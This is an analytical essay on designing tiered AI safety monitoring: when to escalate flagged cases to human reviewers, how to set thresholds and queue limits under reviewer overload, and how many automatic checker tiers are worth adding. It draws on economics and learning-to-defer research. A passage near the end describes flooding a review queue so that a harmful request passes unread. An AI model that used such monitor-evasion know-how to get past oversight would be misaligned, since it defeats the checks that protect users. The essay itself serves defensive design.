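Garicano's workers pass up whatever they can't solve, because in his model they have no reason to do anything else. Shumsky and Pinker study a gatekeeper who may have such a reason. She knows her own ability and how complex each problem is, but the firm doesn't. Shumsky and Pinker show that paying her a bonus based on how often she refers customers doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also have to pay her for the number of customers she serves, because she can reach any referral rate while serving very few. When gatekeepers differ in ability, the firm can offer two contracts and let each gatekeeper choose the one that suits her, or design a single contract that leads them all to make the right decisions.

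Gatekeepers' judgement can vary widely. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a bank call centre where, among agents handling problems with access to online banking, some transferred 3.8% of calls and others 36.9%. The bank then introduced a scorecard that counted transfers towards bonuses and shift assignments, and over six months the median rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people who were penalised for each transfer made fewer transfers than the size of the penalty justified. An organisation that penalises junior reviewers for escalating cases to senior ones should expect the same effect.

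Contracts are even harder to write when the tiers belong to different firms. *Outsourcing a two-level service process* (Lee, Pinker and Shumsky, 2012) finds that a client can write an ideal contract if it outsources only the gatekeepers or only the experts. If it outsources both to one vendor, an ideal contract may exist only under an unlikely combination of conditions. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos) shows that fixed-price referrals can fail because whoever diagnoses an opportunity knows more about it than whoever receives it. Sharing the income can solve that problem, but it weakens each side's incentive to work. An AI developer that hires an outside firm to do both its first and second human review would probably face similar difficulties.

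Bonuses can't bias an automatic checker, which is an argument for letting software do the routing. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper, weighs this against a person's ability to learn things the software can't, for example by talking to the customer. Let a measure how far the person's incentives distort her referrals, and let v be the variance of the information that she has and the algorithm lacks. When there is little such information, the algorithm should do the routing if |a| > √v. The paper also finds that screening customers with an algorithm before they reach a human gatekeeper helps if she refers too few people, but not if she refers too many.

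In most monitoring, a person at the lower tier would read the same transcript as the checker, so v is small and even a modest distortion makes software the better choice. v is larger when a reviewer can ask a customer what a request was for, or ask an engineer whether an agent had permission to delete a file, so those cases are better left to people who have time to ask.

Software can still learn to escalate too little if its developer gives it the wrong target. A checker trained with a charge for each escalation will decide which cases to keep based on that charge, even if it differs from the actual cost of a review. If the company set the charge at $40 to protect its reviewers' time when a review actually cost $20, the band for perfect reviewers would shrink from 0.002–0.6 to 0.004–0.2.

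## How should thresholds move when reviewers are overloaded?

Charging $40 for a $20 review may be right on a busy day, though it is a mistake as a permanent setting. While a reviewer spends ten minutes on one case, another case goes unread, and the company loses whatever it would have saved by reading that one. The review price has to include that loss, so it rises when reviewers run short of time, and the escalation band narrows from both ends.

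### Spending a fixed daily budget

Suppose first that the company can see all of a day's cases before its reviewers start, and that the reviewers can read 960 of them. The company should estimate how much loss reviewing each case would avoid, rank the cases from most to least, and send the top 960 to the reviewers. The estimated loss avoided by reviewing the 960th case is that day's review price.

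Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that no other rule does better. They took the checker as given and capped the share of cases that may go to people. The best rule subtracts the reviewer's expected loss on each case from the checker's and sends up the cases where the difference is above a single cutoff. That cutoff is the value of τ, zero or more, that minimizes

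τb + the average of max(difference − τ, 0),

where b is the cap, here 0.00096. Raising τ slightly increases the first term in proportion to b and reduces the second in proportion to the share of cases still above τ. The two effects cancel when exactly a share b of cases is above the cutoff. If fewer cases than that would benefit from a review, the cutoff is zero, because the reviewers have time to spare.

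As an example of the rule, suppose a second automatic tier sorts the company's 10,094 flagged cases into six groups with calibrated scores. The last two columns give the loss one review avoids, before subtracting the cost of the review.

| Chance of harm | Cases | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who misses one harmful case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | $10 | none |
| 0.3 | 100 | $35 | none |
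| 0.05 | 460 | $47.50 | none |
| 0.008 | 500 | $49.60 | $33.60 |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | $30 | $24 |
| 0.000375 | 7,994 | $3.75 | $3 |

At $20 a review, perfect reviewers should read the four groups from 0.3 down to 0.003, which hold 2,060 cases. Only 960 fit, so the company should keep the groups at 0.05 and 0.008 and drop the other two. Any price between $35 and $47.50 leads to this choice. At $40, for example, reviewers should read cases from 0.004 to 0.2. As the price rises further, the two thresholds move closer together until they meet near 0.005 at about $50. Above that price, no case is worth a review.

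On these numbers, the best 960 reviews avoid losses of about $46,700 a day. If the reviewers started with the most suspicious cases instead, they would avoid about $43,600, because they would use 140 reviews on cases the company could just as well stop without review. If they read cases from the original band in random order, they would avoid only about $37,400.

When reviewers are overloaded, the company loses money at both ends of the band. At the top, it stops the 100 cases scored 0.3 without reading them, which wrongly stops 70 harmless ones and costs $3,500. At the bottom, it passes 1,000 cases scored 0.003 without reading them, and the three harmful ones cost $30,000. About 90% of the loss comes from cases that look nearly harmless, and nobody is likely to complain about them.

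The ranking changes if reviewers miss one harmful case in five. They should skip the group at 0.05, because the harm they would let through outweighs the wrongful stops they would prevent. They should read all 500 cases at 0.008 and fill the remaining time with 460 of the cases at 0.003, so the price is $24. At a price above about $40, no case is worth these reviewers' time.

Okati and colleagues also found that a company has to allow for disagreement among reviewers when it estimates their loss. Suppose a harmful case counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and half the reviewers would call a particular harmful case harmless. Their average verdict is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. But a single reviewer will judge the case, with a squared error of either 0 or 1, so the expected error is 0.5. A company that uses the average verdict will overrate its reviewers on the cases they disagree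 about and send them too many cases.

Cases also differ in how long they take to review, so the company should rank them by loss avoided per minute. At a price of $40 for ten minutes, or $4 a minute, reviewing an agent session that takes half an hour to read would have to avoid a loss of $120. No review can do that when stopping the session would cost only $50. Long transcripts should therefore be the first to go unreviewed when reviewers are busy, unless stopping those sessions is expensive or an automatic tier can shorten the transcripts. Asking reviewers to read faster may not help, since tired or hurried people may miss more.

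### Budgets for each reviewer

A cap on the average share of cases sent to reviewers can still leave them overloaded on some days. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that balancing the workload over a month is different from balancing it every day. Their system divides cases into batches, such as one day's work, and gives each reviewer a separate limit for each batch. The company sets these limits when it runs the system, so it can adjust for a reviewer's illness without retraining.

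The system has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model estimates the chance that a particular reviewer would judge the case correctly, and it can learn this from past cases that each had only one reviewer. An optimizer then assigns the whole batch at once, which is necessary because the same person may be the best reviewer for every case.

Alves and colleagues tested this on artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A screening model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared them about equally. In the central setting, a wrongly rejected application cost 5.7% as much as a missed fraud. Counting a missed fraud as 1, the losses per 100 alerts were as follows:

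| How the alerts were decided | Loss |
|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 |
| Classifier decides alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to analysts and classifier | 4.0 |
| Best analyst first, next best when she is full | 3.63 |
| Whole batch assigned at once | 3.4 |

Across six settings, assigning the batch as a whole reduced losses by 6% to 15% compared with filling up the best analysts first, and the improvement was statistically clear in five of them. The two methods also model the analysts differently, which may account for part of the improvement. The test doesn't measure the value of human review, because Alves and colleagues built their analysts to be better on average than rejecting every alert.

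Okati and colleagues train the checker for the share of cases it will keep, while Alves and colleagues train it to judge any alert so that it can still be used when people are unavailable. The second approach suits a company whose reviewers are often overloaded.

### Why fixed thresholds fail once cases queue

A company can rank a day's cases only if it has them all in advance. In practice, cases arrive one at a time, and the company must decide whether to queue each one without knowing which cases will come later. BACID (Balanced Admission for Classification, Idiosyncrasy and Delay) is an algorithm for making this decision in content moderation.

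When a post arrives, the platform provisionally keeps or removes it and decides whether to put it in the review queue. A reviewer who reaches the post learns whether it is harmful and reverses the provisional decision if it was wrong. Until then, a wrong decision does damage in every period in which people would still be viewing the post. If this lifetime is ℓ periods and the expected loss per period under the better provisional decision is x, the expected total loss is xℓ for a post that nobody reviews and xd for one reviewed after d periods. A review that comes after the lifetime has ended prevents no loss.

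The usual practice is to set two fixed thresholds, one for removing posts automatically and one for sending them to people. To see how this fails, suppose one post arrives every period, all posts get the same score, and reviewers finish one post every two periods on average. A rule that considers only the score must send up every post or none. Sending none leaves the reviewers idle, while sending all of them makes the queue grow until each post's lifetime is over before a reviewer reads it. Sending up about half the posts would avoid about half the loss.

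The company has the same problem with its 10,094 flagged cases if it relies on the cheap checker alone, which can't tell them apart.

BACID admits a post when

βxℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same kind already waiting.

The left side is the loss from leaving the post unreviewed, scaled down by β, and the right side represents the delay that another post would add. With K kinds of post, β is 1/√(Kℓ), where ℓ is the longest lifetime of any kind. If there is one kind of post, with a lifetime of 400 periods and an expected loss of 1 per period, β is 1/20 and BACID admits posts while no more than 20 are waiting. If the expected loss per period were 0.5, it would stop admitting them once more than ten were waiting. Each waiting post raises the loss that reviewing the next one must avoid for BACID to admit it.

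Suppose that posts arrive, and reviewers finish them, at the same average rate of one every two periods. The best queue limit is then roughly the square root of a post's lifetime, because it balances two kinds of waste. A low limit sometimes turns posts away shortly before the reviewers run out of work, while a high limit makes posts wait. With a lifetime of 400 periods, the loss per period is at least 19 for a limit of 5, at least about 9.5 for a limit of 20, and at least 26 for a limit of 100. Admitting nothing loses 200 per period.

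A more general version of this has been proved for BACID. It concerns *regret*, the extra loss compared with an ideal system that knows the traffic in advance and reviews admitted posts without delay. If a rule sends every post to people, or none, its worst-case regret per period grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. BACID's regret per period grows at most in proportion to the square root of that lifetime, and in some settings no fixed rule based on the queue's length can improve on that rate. If posts stay relevant for four times as long, the guaranteed limit on BACID's regret roughly doubles, while the worst-case regret of the other two rules quadruples. These results give rates of growth without constants, so a company can't use them to work out how much it would save.

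The simulations are closer to a real overload. Posts of two kinds arrived at a combined rate of 0.6 per period for 500,000 periods. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods, who could together finish 0.45 posts per period, and two reviewers for 1,000 periods. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that knew the arrival rates and the number of reviewers and adjusted its admissions to both. The five rules' losses grew roughly in proportion to the lifetime of posts.

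BACID also chooses which post a reviewer reads next. For each kind of post, it multiplies the number waiting by the speed at which reviewers handle that kind. It then selects the oldest post of the kind with the highest result.

### Learning while the reviewers are busy

BACID requires the expected loss for each kind of post. It can fail badly if it learns this loss by starting with optimistic estimates of how useful a review would be and correcting them as reviews come in. For example, half of a platform's text posts and 95% of its videos might be harmful, but texts stay relevant 96 times as long. If texts have filled the queue before the first video arrives, the text queue is always the longest, and reviewers may never get to a video. The platform then has no evidence about videos and keeps them all by default.

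An extended algorithm, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds one post at a time, and reviewers always read that post first. It is of a kind that the platform can't yet confidently call harmful or harmless on average. The platform needs few such reviews, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the running time. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no videos, while reviews under OLBACID showed early on that most of them were harmful.

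Another version describes each post by its features, so that evidence about one kind of post helps with others. It also groups kinds of post that take about the same time to review. Without this grouping, a platform with thousands of kinds would have a short queue for each and admit too many posts for review overall.

A monitoring company could set aside a few review slots a day in the same way. If common phishing requests fill the queue, a new kind of attack on AI agents may never reach a reviewer, however often it occurs. A rule based only on current losses leaves out the value of what the company would learn from a review about future cases.

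BACID assumes that reviewers are never wrong and that a harmful post does the same damage in every period. Neither assumption holds in most monitoring. An agent that sends customer records to a stranger does nearly all the damage at once, and a review an hour later can't reverse it.

### A price that depends on the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system in which a language model answers questions and gives a confidence level with each answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for experts, who are always right. Each review carries a fixed penalty, and each question in the queue adds a further penalty for every round it waits.

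The best rule is to send a question up when

expected cost of an error > marginal cost of a review.

The marginal cost of sending an answer up for review is the review fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. It has no other parts because accepting the answer and sending it up lead to the same future apart from that extra question. It depends on how many questions are waiting and how many rounds are left.

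In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds eight. In the last round, the formulas give these results:

| Questions waiting | Send up answers less likely to be right than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

If waiting carried no penalty, the system would escalate any case below 75%. In earlier rounds, when more questions remain, the threshold for an empty queue is at most 69%.

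The company could set its own thresholds in a similar way. Suppose that it pauses every case in the queue, and that each minute of waiting costs it $0.50. Its twenty reviewers finish two cases a minute between them. Counting only the new case's own wait, the band then depends on the queue like this:

| Cases waiting | Wait | Review price | Escalation band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $20 | 0.002 to 0.6 |
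| 40 | 20 minutes | $30 | 0.003 to 0.4 |
| 80 | 40 minutes | $40 | 0.004 to 0.2 |
| 120 | 60 minutes | $50 | none |

The actual loss from admitting a case is somewhat larger, because each admitted case also adds half a minute to the wait of every case that joins behind it before the queue empties.

Under this rule, the queue corrects itself. When it is short, the band is wide and more cases join than the reviewers can finish. As it grows, the band narrows until cases join only as fast as the reviewers finish them. With the six groups of cases above, arriving evenly through the day, the queue would settle at a little over sixty. The company wouldn't have to forecast its traffic or define a busy day in advance, but it would have to estimate what a minute of waiting costs.

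### Pessimism about the checker

The rule also requires knowing how accurate the model is at each confidence level. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* presents an algorithm, KL-PBD, that learns this during operation. It learns only from the experts' answers, which arrive late when the queue is long. For each confidence level, KL-PBD takes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the answers so far, then applies the rule that would be best if that figure were correct.

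Suppose the system will run for 100,000 rounds. If nine of the first ten reviewed answers at some confidence level are right, KL-PBD treats the level as only about 15% accurate. That figure rises to about 68% after 90 right answers out of 100, and to about 84% after 900 out of 1,000. KL-PBD therefore keeps sending answers to the experts when few at that confidence level have been reviewed, provided the queue isn't too long. After a lucky start, an algorithm that used the observed accuracy instead might stop consulting the experts too soon.

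The paper measures the total extra loss compared with a system that knows every accuracy from the start. If the accuracies are all clearly above or below the thresholds, this loss grows with the number of confidence levels times the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the product of confidence levels and rounds, so 100 times as many rounds lead to about ten times the extra loss. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can achieve substantially better rates in general.

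The researchers tested KL-PBD with two small Qwen language models on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Each model answered every question twenty times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The experts were simulated. Each test covered 100,000 questions, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

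Confidence was informative on the mathematics questions, where a simple rule that treated it as a true probability did about as well as KL-PBD. It was almost useless on the medical questions. Even when all twenty answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The simple rule's extra cost on those questions was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ did best in all six combinations of model and question set, with as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's extra cost, so some caution helped but KL-PBD was too cautious.

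The researchers also compared KL-PBD with algorithms that ignored the queue. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts answered every question before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, KL-PBD generally performed much better than the other algorithms.

For monitoring, the rule for using the backlog seems more useful than the learning method. The models in these tests made mistakes often enough that a few hundred reviews revealed a lot about each confidence level. In the running example, however, the company passes a case without review only if its chance of being harmful is below 0.002. Over a run of 100 days, or 100 million cases, KL-PBD would need about 10,700 reviews of cases with similar scores, all of them harmless, before it treated the chance as that low. Those reviews would occupy all twenty reviewers for eleven days, for a single confidence level. A company would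 do better to start from scores calibrated by another method and adjust the threshold according to the backlog.

### What happens when the queue is full?

Eventually, a case that deserves review will arrive when reviewers have no capacity for it. The company can allow the customer's request or the agent's action, block it, or pause it until a reviewer is free.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system accepts the model's answer when the queue is full. A monitoring system that did the same would pass every case that overflowed. BACID keeps whichever provisional decision has the lower expected loss, which is the better default. Under that rule, the company would stop overflow cases with a probability of harm above 0.005 and pass the rest, as it would if it had no reviewers.

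In the results from Alves and colleagues, rejecting every alert was about as good as letting the classifier decide each one when a wrongful rejection cost only about 1% as much as a missed fraud. When a wrongful rejection cost 28.5% as much, rejecting every alert lost 1.7 to 3.8 times as much as using the classifier. Stopping every case that reviewers can't get to is therefore reasonable only where wrongly stopping a case does much less harm than missing a bad one.

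The costs in this comparison should include only what a later review couldn't recover. Suppose that a review the next morning could undo 90% of the harm, for example by closing a fraudulent account before it has done much damage. Letting a harmful case through overnight then costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, and the switching point rises from 0.005 to about 0.048. The company could let most of its flagged cases proceed and check them later. But the $1,000 cost applies only if somebody does review the case. If the case has dropped out of the queue, the threshold should stay at 0.005.

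Reversible stops, by contrast, lower the switching point. If the company can restore a suspended account within the hour, so that a wrongful stop costs $5 instead of $50, the switching point is about 0.0005. Suspending first and reviewing later is then right for any case above that point, again provided that the review takes place.

Holding suits actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or transferring money, as long as a pause does little damage. A held case needs a deadline of an hour at most, because at $0.50 a minute plus $20 for the review, an hour's wait costs $50, as much as a wrongful stop. When the hour is up, the company should fall back on the 0.005 rule. Some actions are dangerous to pause, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving data between two systems. It would be safer to check such an action before it starts, or to keep a few reviewers free for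 it even while other cases wait.

Attackers may also try to fill the queue. If overflow cases always pass, an attacker can send thousands of suspicious but harmless requests and slip a harmful one in behind them. Blocking all overflow cases instead would let the same flood shut out legitimate customers. Deciding by score reduces the first risk but doesn't remove it, because cases scoring between 0.002 and 0.005 go to a reviewer on a quiet day but pass unread on a busy one. BACID's separate count for each kind of case helps a little, since a flood of one kind raises the threshold only for that kind. But BACID also tends to send reviewers to the longest queue, so the flood would still take up most of their time. Limiting how many cases each customer can have in the queue would address that more directly, though an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

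## How many tiers are worth having?

A narrower escalation band shortens an overloaded queue only by leaving cases unread. The company could instead add an automatic tier between the cheap checker and the reviewers, so that fewer harmless cases enter the queue.

Suppose this middle tier is a language model that reads each of the 10,094 flagged cases, at $1 a case. It catches 90% of the harmful cases among them and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones.

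| | Flagged by the cheap checker | Escalated by the middle tier | Cleared by the middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 500 | 9,499 |
| Total | 10,094 | about 585 | about 9,509 |

The reviewers can now read everything that reaches them, with time left for about 375 more cases a day. One in seven of the cases they open is harmful, up from one in 106. But the two automatic tiers catch only 85.5% of harmful cases, down from 95% with the cheap checker alone.

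### When does a new tier pay for itself?

A new tier is worth adding when

reviews saved × review price > cost of running the tier + harm it wrongly clears.

Suppose the company could hire as many perfect reviewers as it wanted at $20 a review. The middle tier would save about 9,500 reviews a day, worth $190,000. Running the tier would cost about $10,000, and the 9.5 harmful cases it clears would cost $95,000. The company's net gain would be about $85,000 a day, or $8.43 for every case the tier reads.

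The harm on the right-hand side includes only cases that the reviewers would have caught, so the tier's filtering mistakes cost the company less when reviewers miss more harmful cases. If reviewers miss one harmful case in five, for example, those mistakes cost $76,000 instead of $95,000.

With only twenty reviewers, the middle tier is worth far more. Without it, the reviewers read 960 flagged cases, and the company does best to stop the other 9,134 unread. That costs about $472,000 a day, nearly all of it from wrongful stops. With the tier, the cost falls to about $117,000. The company lets 9.5 more harmful cases through each day but stops about 9,000 fewer harmless ones. The shortage of reviewers had raised the review price in the test from $20 to almost $50.

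The result depends heavily on the tier's detection rate. At $20 a review, the tier pays for itself only if it catches more than about 81% of the harmful cases it sees. If a missed harm cost $100,000, the tier would have to catch about 98%.

The company should also use the 375 spare reviews. It could loosen the middle tier's threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 8.7%, which would fill the reviewers' day. If that raised the tier's detection rate from 90% to 94%, the company would catch 3.8 more harmful cases, worth $38,000, for about $7,500 of extra review time.

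A third automatic tier does much worse. Suppose it also catches 90% of harmful cases, raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones and costs $1 a case. It would cut the reviewers' load from 585 cases to about 102, saving less than $10,000 in reviews, but it would wrongly clear 8.6 harmful cases, which would cost $85,500. To pay for itself, it would have to catch about 99% of the harmful cases it received. It has only 500 harmless cases to remove, compared with 9,999 for the middle tier, but each missed harmful case costs just as much. A system with four automatic layers, like the one OpenAI describes, therefore needs later layers that miss almost no harmful cases, or that gather evidence for reviewers instead of clearing cases.

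### When two tiers make the same mistakes

The middle tier's 5% false-alarm rate is the figure most likely to be wrong, because the two checkers' errors are correlated. A lecturer's notes on computer viruses, for example, may look dangerous to both. If the middle tier's developer measured the rate on ordinary traffic, it is probably too low for the cases that reach that tier.

If the rate on those cases is really 20%, about 2,085 cases a day go to the reviewers, more than twice what they can read. The tier is still worth running because it would cut the company's total cost from $472,000 a day to about $178,000, but the company would again have to stop more than a thousand cases a day unread. Before deciding how many reviewers to employ, the company should measure the tier on the cases it will actually receive, as Jung and colleagues did with their cascade of judges.

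Shared misses have the opposite effect in a cascade. Suppose the middle tier would catch 90 of the day's 100 harmful cases if it read all the traffic. If its ten misses include the five that the first tier misses, the cascade catches 90. If the two tiers miss different cases, it catches 85. An ideal middle tier would therefore disagree with the first about harmless cases and agree with it about harmful ones. The drawback is that running the middle tier on more of the traffic wouldn't find the five cases that both tiers miss.

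Using different kinds of checkers can reduce shared errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's production safeguard, compared a probe with two language-model classifiers, one about three times the size of the other. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the larger classifier's scores with the probe's also worked better than averaging them with the smaller classifier's.

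Anthropic's system therefore keeps the probe's evidence after escalation, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45% in the conversation's final score. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attempted jailbreaks, but false alarms on harmless traffic are what overload a queue. A company would need to check separately how often its tiers raise the same false alarms.

### Should every tier have to agree?

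A cascade stops a case only if every tier flags it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same kind of rule in organisations that choose which projects to fund. It calls an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs approval from every level, and a polyarchy if one approval is enough because an evaluator can take up a project that another has rejected.

If two evaluators each independently approve a project of a given kind with probability q, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability q². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 2q − q². The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

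In monitoring, flagging a case corresponds to approving a project. Suppose that the company has two independent checkers, each with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and no reviewers. Leaving out the cost of running the checkers, the daily losses are:

| The company stops a case if | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped | Loss at $10,000 per missed harm | Loss at $1,000,000 per missed harm |
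|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags it (only one in use) | 5 | 9,999 | $550,000 | $5.5 million |
| Both flag it | 9.75 | 100 | $102,500 | $9.8 million |
| Either flags it | 0.25 | 19,898 | $997,000 | $1.2 million |

Requiring checkers to agree is the best option when a missed harm costs $10,000 and the worst when it costs $1,000,000. A company that monitors for both petty fraud and biological weapons might reasonably use a cascade for fraud, so that checkers must agree, and let any single checker escalate a suspected weapons case.

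If either checker can raise the alarm on its own, the second checker has to read every case. At $1 a case, that would cost $1,000,000 a day, compared with about $10,000 in a cascade. This is affordable only if both checkers are very cheap, like two probes, or if the company can first narrow the traffic to the dangerous subject.

### What limits the number of layers?

In Garicano's exponential case, the leftover problems always have the same distribution, so if one layer of helpers is worth having, the next is too. The only limit is that the firm must employ whole people. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers and helpers, a third layer of helpers would need only about six-tenths of a person. A firm would need about 1,700 people to keep one person busy in that layer, and nearly twelve times as many to keep one busy in the layer above.

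*Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* presents a later model in the same line of research, in which the top manager works a fixed number of hours. Adding a layer then means paying for all of those hours, even if a small firm has too few hard problems to fill them.

Monitoring lacks the property that makes Garicano's layers repeat, because the mix of cases changes at each tier. In the running example, the harmful share rises from 0.01% to 0.9% and then to 14.6%. The third automatic tier therefore fails the test, even though it is as accurate as the second and costs the same per case.

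Garicano's model also leaves out delay. In Beggs (2001), *Queues and Hierarchies*, a hierarchy saves money because unskilled workers can handle most tasks, but tasks that need a skilled worker may take longer because they pass through several layers first. In monitoring, the delay is longest for harmful cases, because they have to go through every tier before a person sees them, while most harmless cases leave after the first tier.

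If the company pauses each flagged case at a cost of $0.50 a minute, a middle tier that takes five minutes adds $2.50 to the cost of every case it reads. If reviews cost $20 each, the middle tier is not worth having if it takes more than about 17 minutes. The limit is shorter for agents that can do damage within seconds, unless the system pauses the agent first.

Saving time doesn't always require fewer layers. In *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, Patacconi (2005) points out that in Beggs's model an organisation can also save time by hiring more low-skilled workers, so that tasks spend less time in queues. For an automatic tier, this would mean running more copies at once.

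Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, worked out when an organisation should have fewer layers because its work is urgent. In the model, managers divide up a task and spend time coordinating their subordinates to avoid duplicated work. The organisation minimises its wage bill plus the cost of delay. Managers on the same level work at the same time, so each layer adds one manager's coordination time to the total delay. Because that time can't fall below some minimum, the best number of layers is always finite.

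In earlier models, layers existed only to let more people work at once, so more urgent tasks called for more layers. Patacconi added a second reason for layers: people work faster when their jobs are narrower. If the number of layers that minimizes wages is at least as large as the number that gets the work done fastest, greater urgency makes the best hierarchy flatter and gives each manager more subordinates. The proof also requires that extra layers and extra subordinates be substitutes.

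Monitoring tiers exist mainly to save money, so Patacconi's result suggests that urgent cases should pass through fewer of them. But when reviewers are overloaded, the middle tier shortens delays by cutting their workload from more than ten times their capacity to about 60% of it. Another tier would help little, because reviewers working at 60% of capacity already have a short queue.

*Learning and Hierarchies in Service Systems*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, models tasks that are either easy or hard, without anyone knowing which at first. Junior staff can finish only the easy ones, so the longer a junior works on a task without success, the more likely it is to be hard. When the organisation can choose both its staffing and its routing, one of the best designs always starts every task with the juniors and passes it up after a time limit. Staffing still costs considerably more than it would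 if difficulty were known in advance, because juniors spend time on tasks they can't finish.

An automatic investigator needs a time limit for the same reason. Bimpikis and Markakis also found that the uncertainty does no harm when preparing a task takes about as long as completing it, because the juniors can do all the preparation and leave the rest to senior staff. In monitoring, a middle tier could collect the logs and mark the relevant passages for a reviewer without deciding anything itself.

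That arrangement works only if reviewers still get the information they need. Patacconi notes that several earlier models of hierarchy focused on the useful information that organisations lose between layers. Suppose the middle tier sends reviewers a summary instead of the transcript, and they therefore miss one in ten of the harmful cases they would otherwise have caught. The company then loses another $85,500 a day, slightly more than the tier's whole gain when reviews cost $20, so it should send reviewers the full transcript along with any summary.

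### What cascades have saved in practice

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's safeguard in several versions, so comparing them shows where the savings in computing came from. The table lists the extra computing each version needed. The earlier safeguards, which checked inputs and outputs separately, are set to 100.

| System | Relative overhead | Traffic sent to a second stage | Production traffic refused |
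|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | none | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading whole conversations | 150 | none | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the single classifier with a cascade of two reduced the overhead by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of three, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

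The small classifier read every conversation, using about a third as much computing on each as the larger classifier, which read only about 10% of them. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total computing. Halving the number of escalations would have saved only about 12%, so the developers had more to gain from making the first stage more efficient.

If the probe uses almost no compute and the classifier reads 5.5 conversations in every 100 instead of the equivalent of 43, the overhead should fall by a factor of about eight. It fell by almost exactly that much, from 27.8 to 3.5. The refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

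An escalation rate of 5.5% is reasonable only because the next tier is a machine. In the running example, 55,000 cases a day would go to the second tier, more than fifty times what the reviewers can read.

A cascade can also save money but fail the test badly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that check each step a coding agent takes. One monitor used a language model to judge every step, at $0.30 per thousand steps. Another was a cascade that first checked each step against 847 fixed text patterns and used the language model only when the pattern matcher was unsure. The cascade sent 25.8% of steps to the model, so it cost 74.2% less.

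| | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms on harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on every step | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Patterns first, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |

If each of the company's million daily cases were an agent session of average length, about thirteen steps, the cascade would save about $2,800 a day. It would also miss 19 or 20 more harmful cases a day, which would cost about $195,000, not counting the extra false alarms.

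The likely reason is that the pattern matcher could make final decisions. When it was confident, it cleared or flagged a step without sending it to the model, and it was often confident and wrong. Anthropic's probe can clear a conversation but can't refuse one, so its false alarms only use extra computing time.

The accuracy figures come from 216 sessions that language models wrote from incidents not used to develop the patterns. On a larger set built from the same incidents as the patterns, the cascade had fewer false alarms than the language model (25.8% compared with 36.4%). A developer who tested only on the larger set could have concluded that the cascade was more precise as well as cheaper.

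The escalation rate was much more stable than the accuracy, rising only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the researchers raised the share of harmful sessions from 1% to 20%. A developer can therefore estimate what a cascade will cost from harmless traffic alone, but needs harmful examples to measure its accuracy.

### Sharing a budget and skipping tiers

Most developers have a single budget for all their tiers. Hua and colleagues (2025) study how best to combine several monitors under a cost limit. Cunningham and colleagues mention this work as an alternative to their own simple cascade.

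Suppose the company in the running example has $20,000 a day to spend on flagged cases. If it spends everything on reviews, it can read 1,000 cases picked at random and will find about nine harmful ones. If it uses the automatic middle tier first, each flagged case costs $1 to check and, on average, another $1.16 to review. The company can then process about 9,260 cases and find about 78 harmful ones, with nearly half the money going to the middle tier.

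The order of the tiers need not be the same for every case. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, combined cascading with routing, in which a system picks one model for each question at the start. Their method, cascade routing, can begin with any model, skip some and stop at any point. At each step, it considers every set of models that it could end up having used, and gives each set the value

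expected quality of the best answer − λ × total cost,

where λ is the value placed on each unit of cost. It then runs the cheapest unused model in the best set, or stops if that set contains no unused model.

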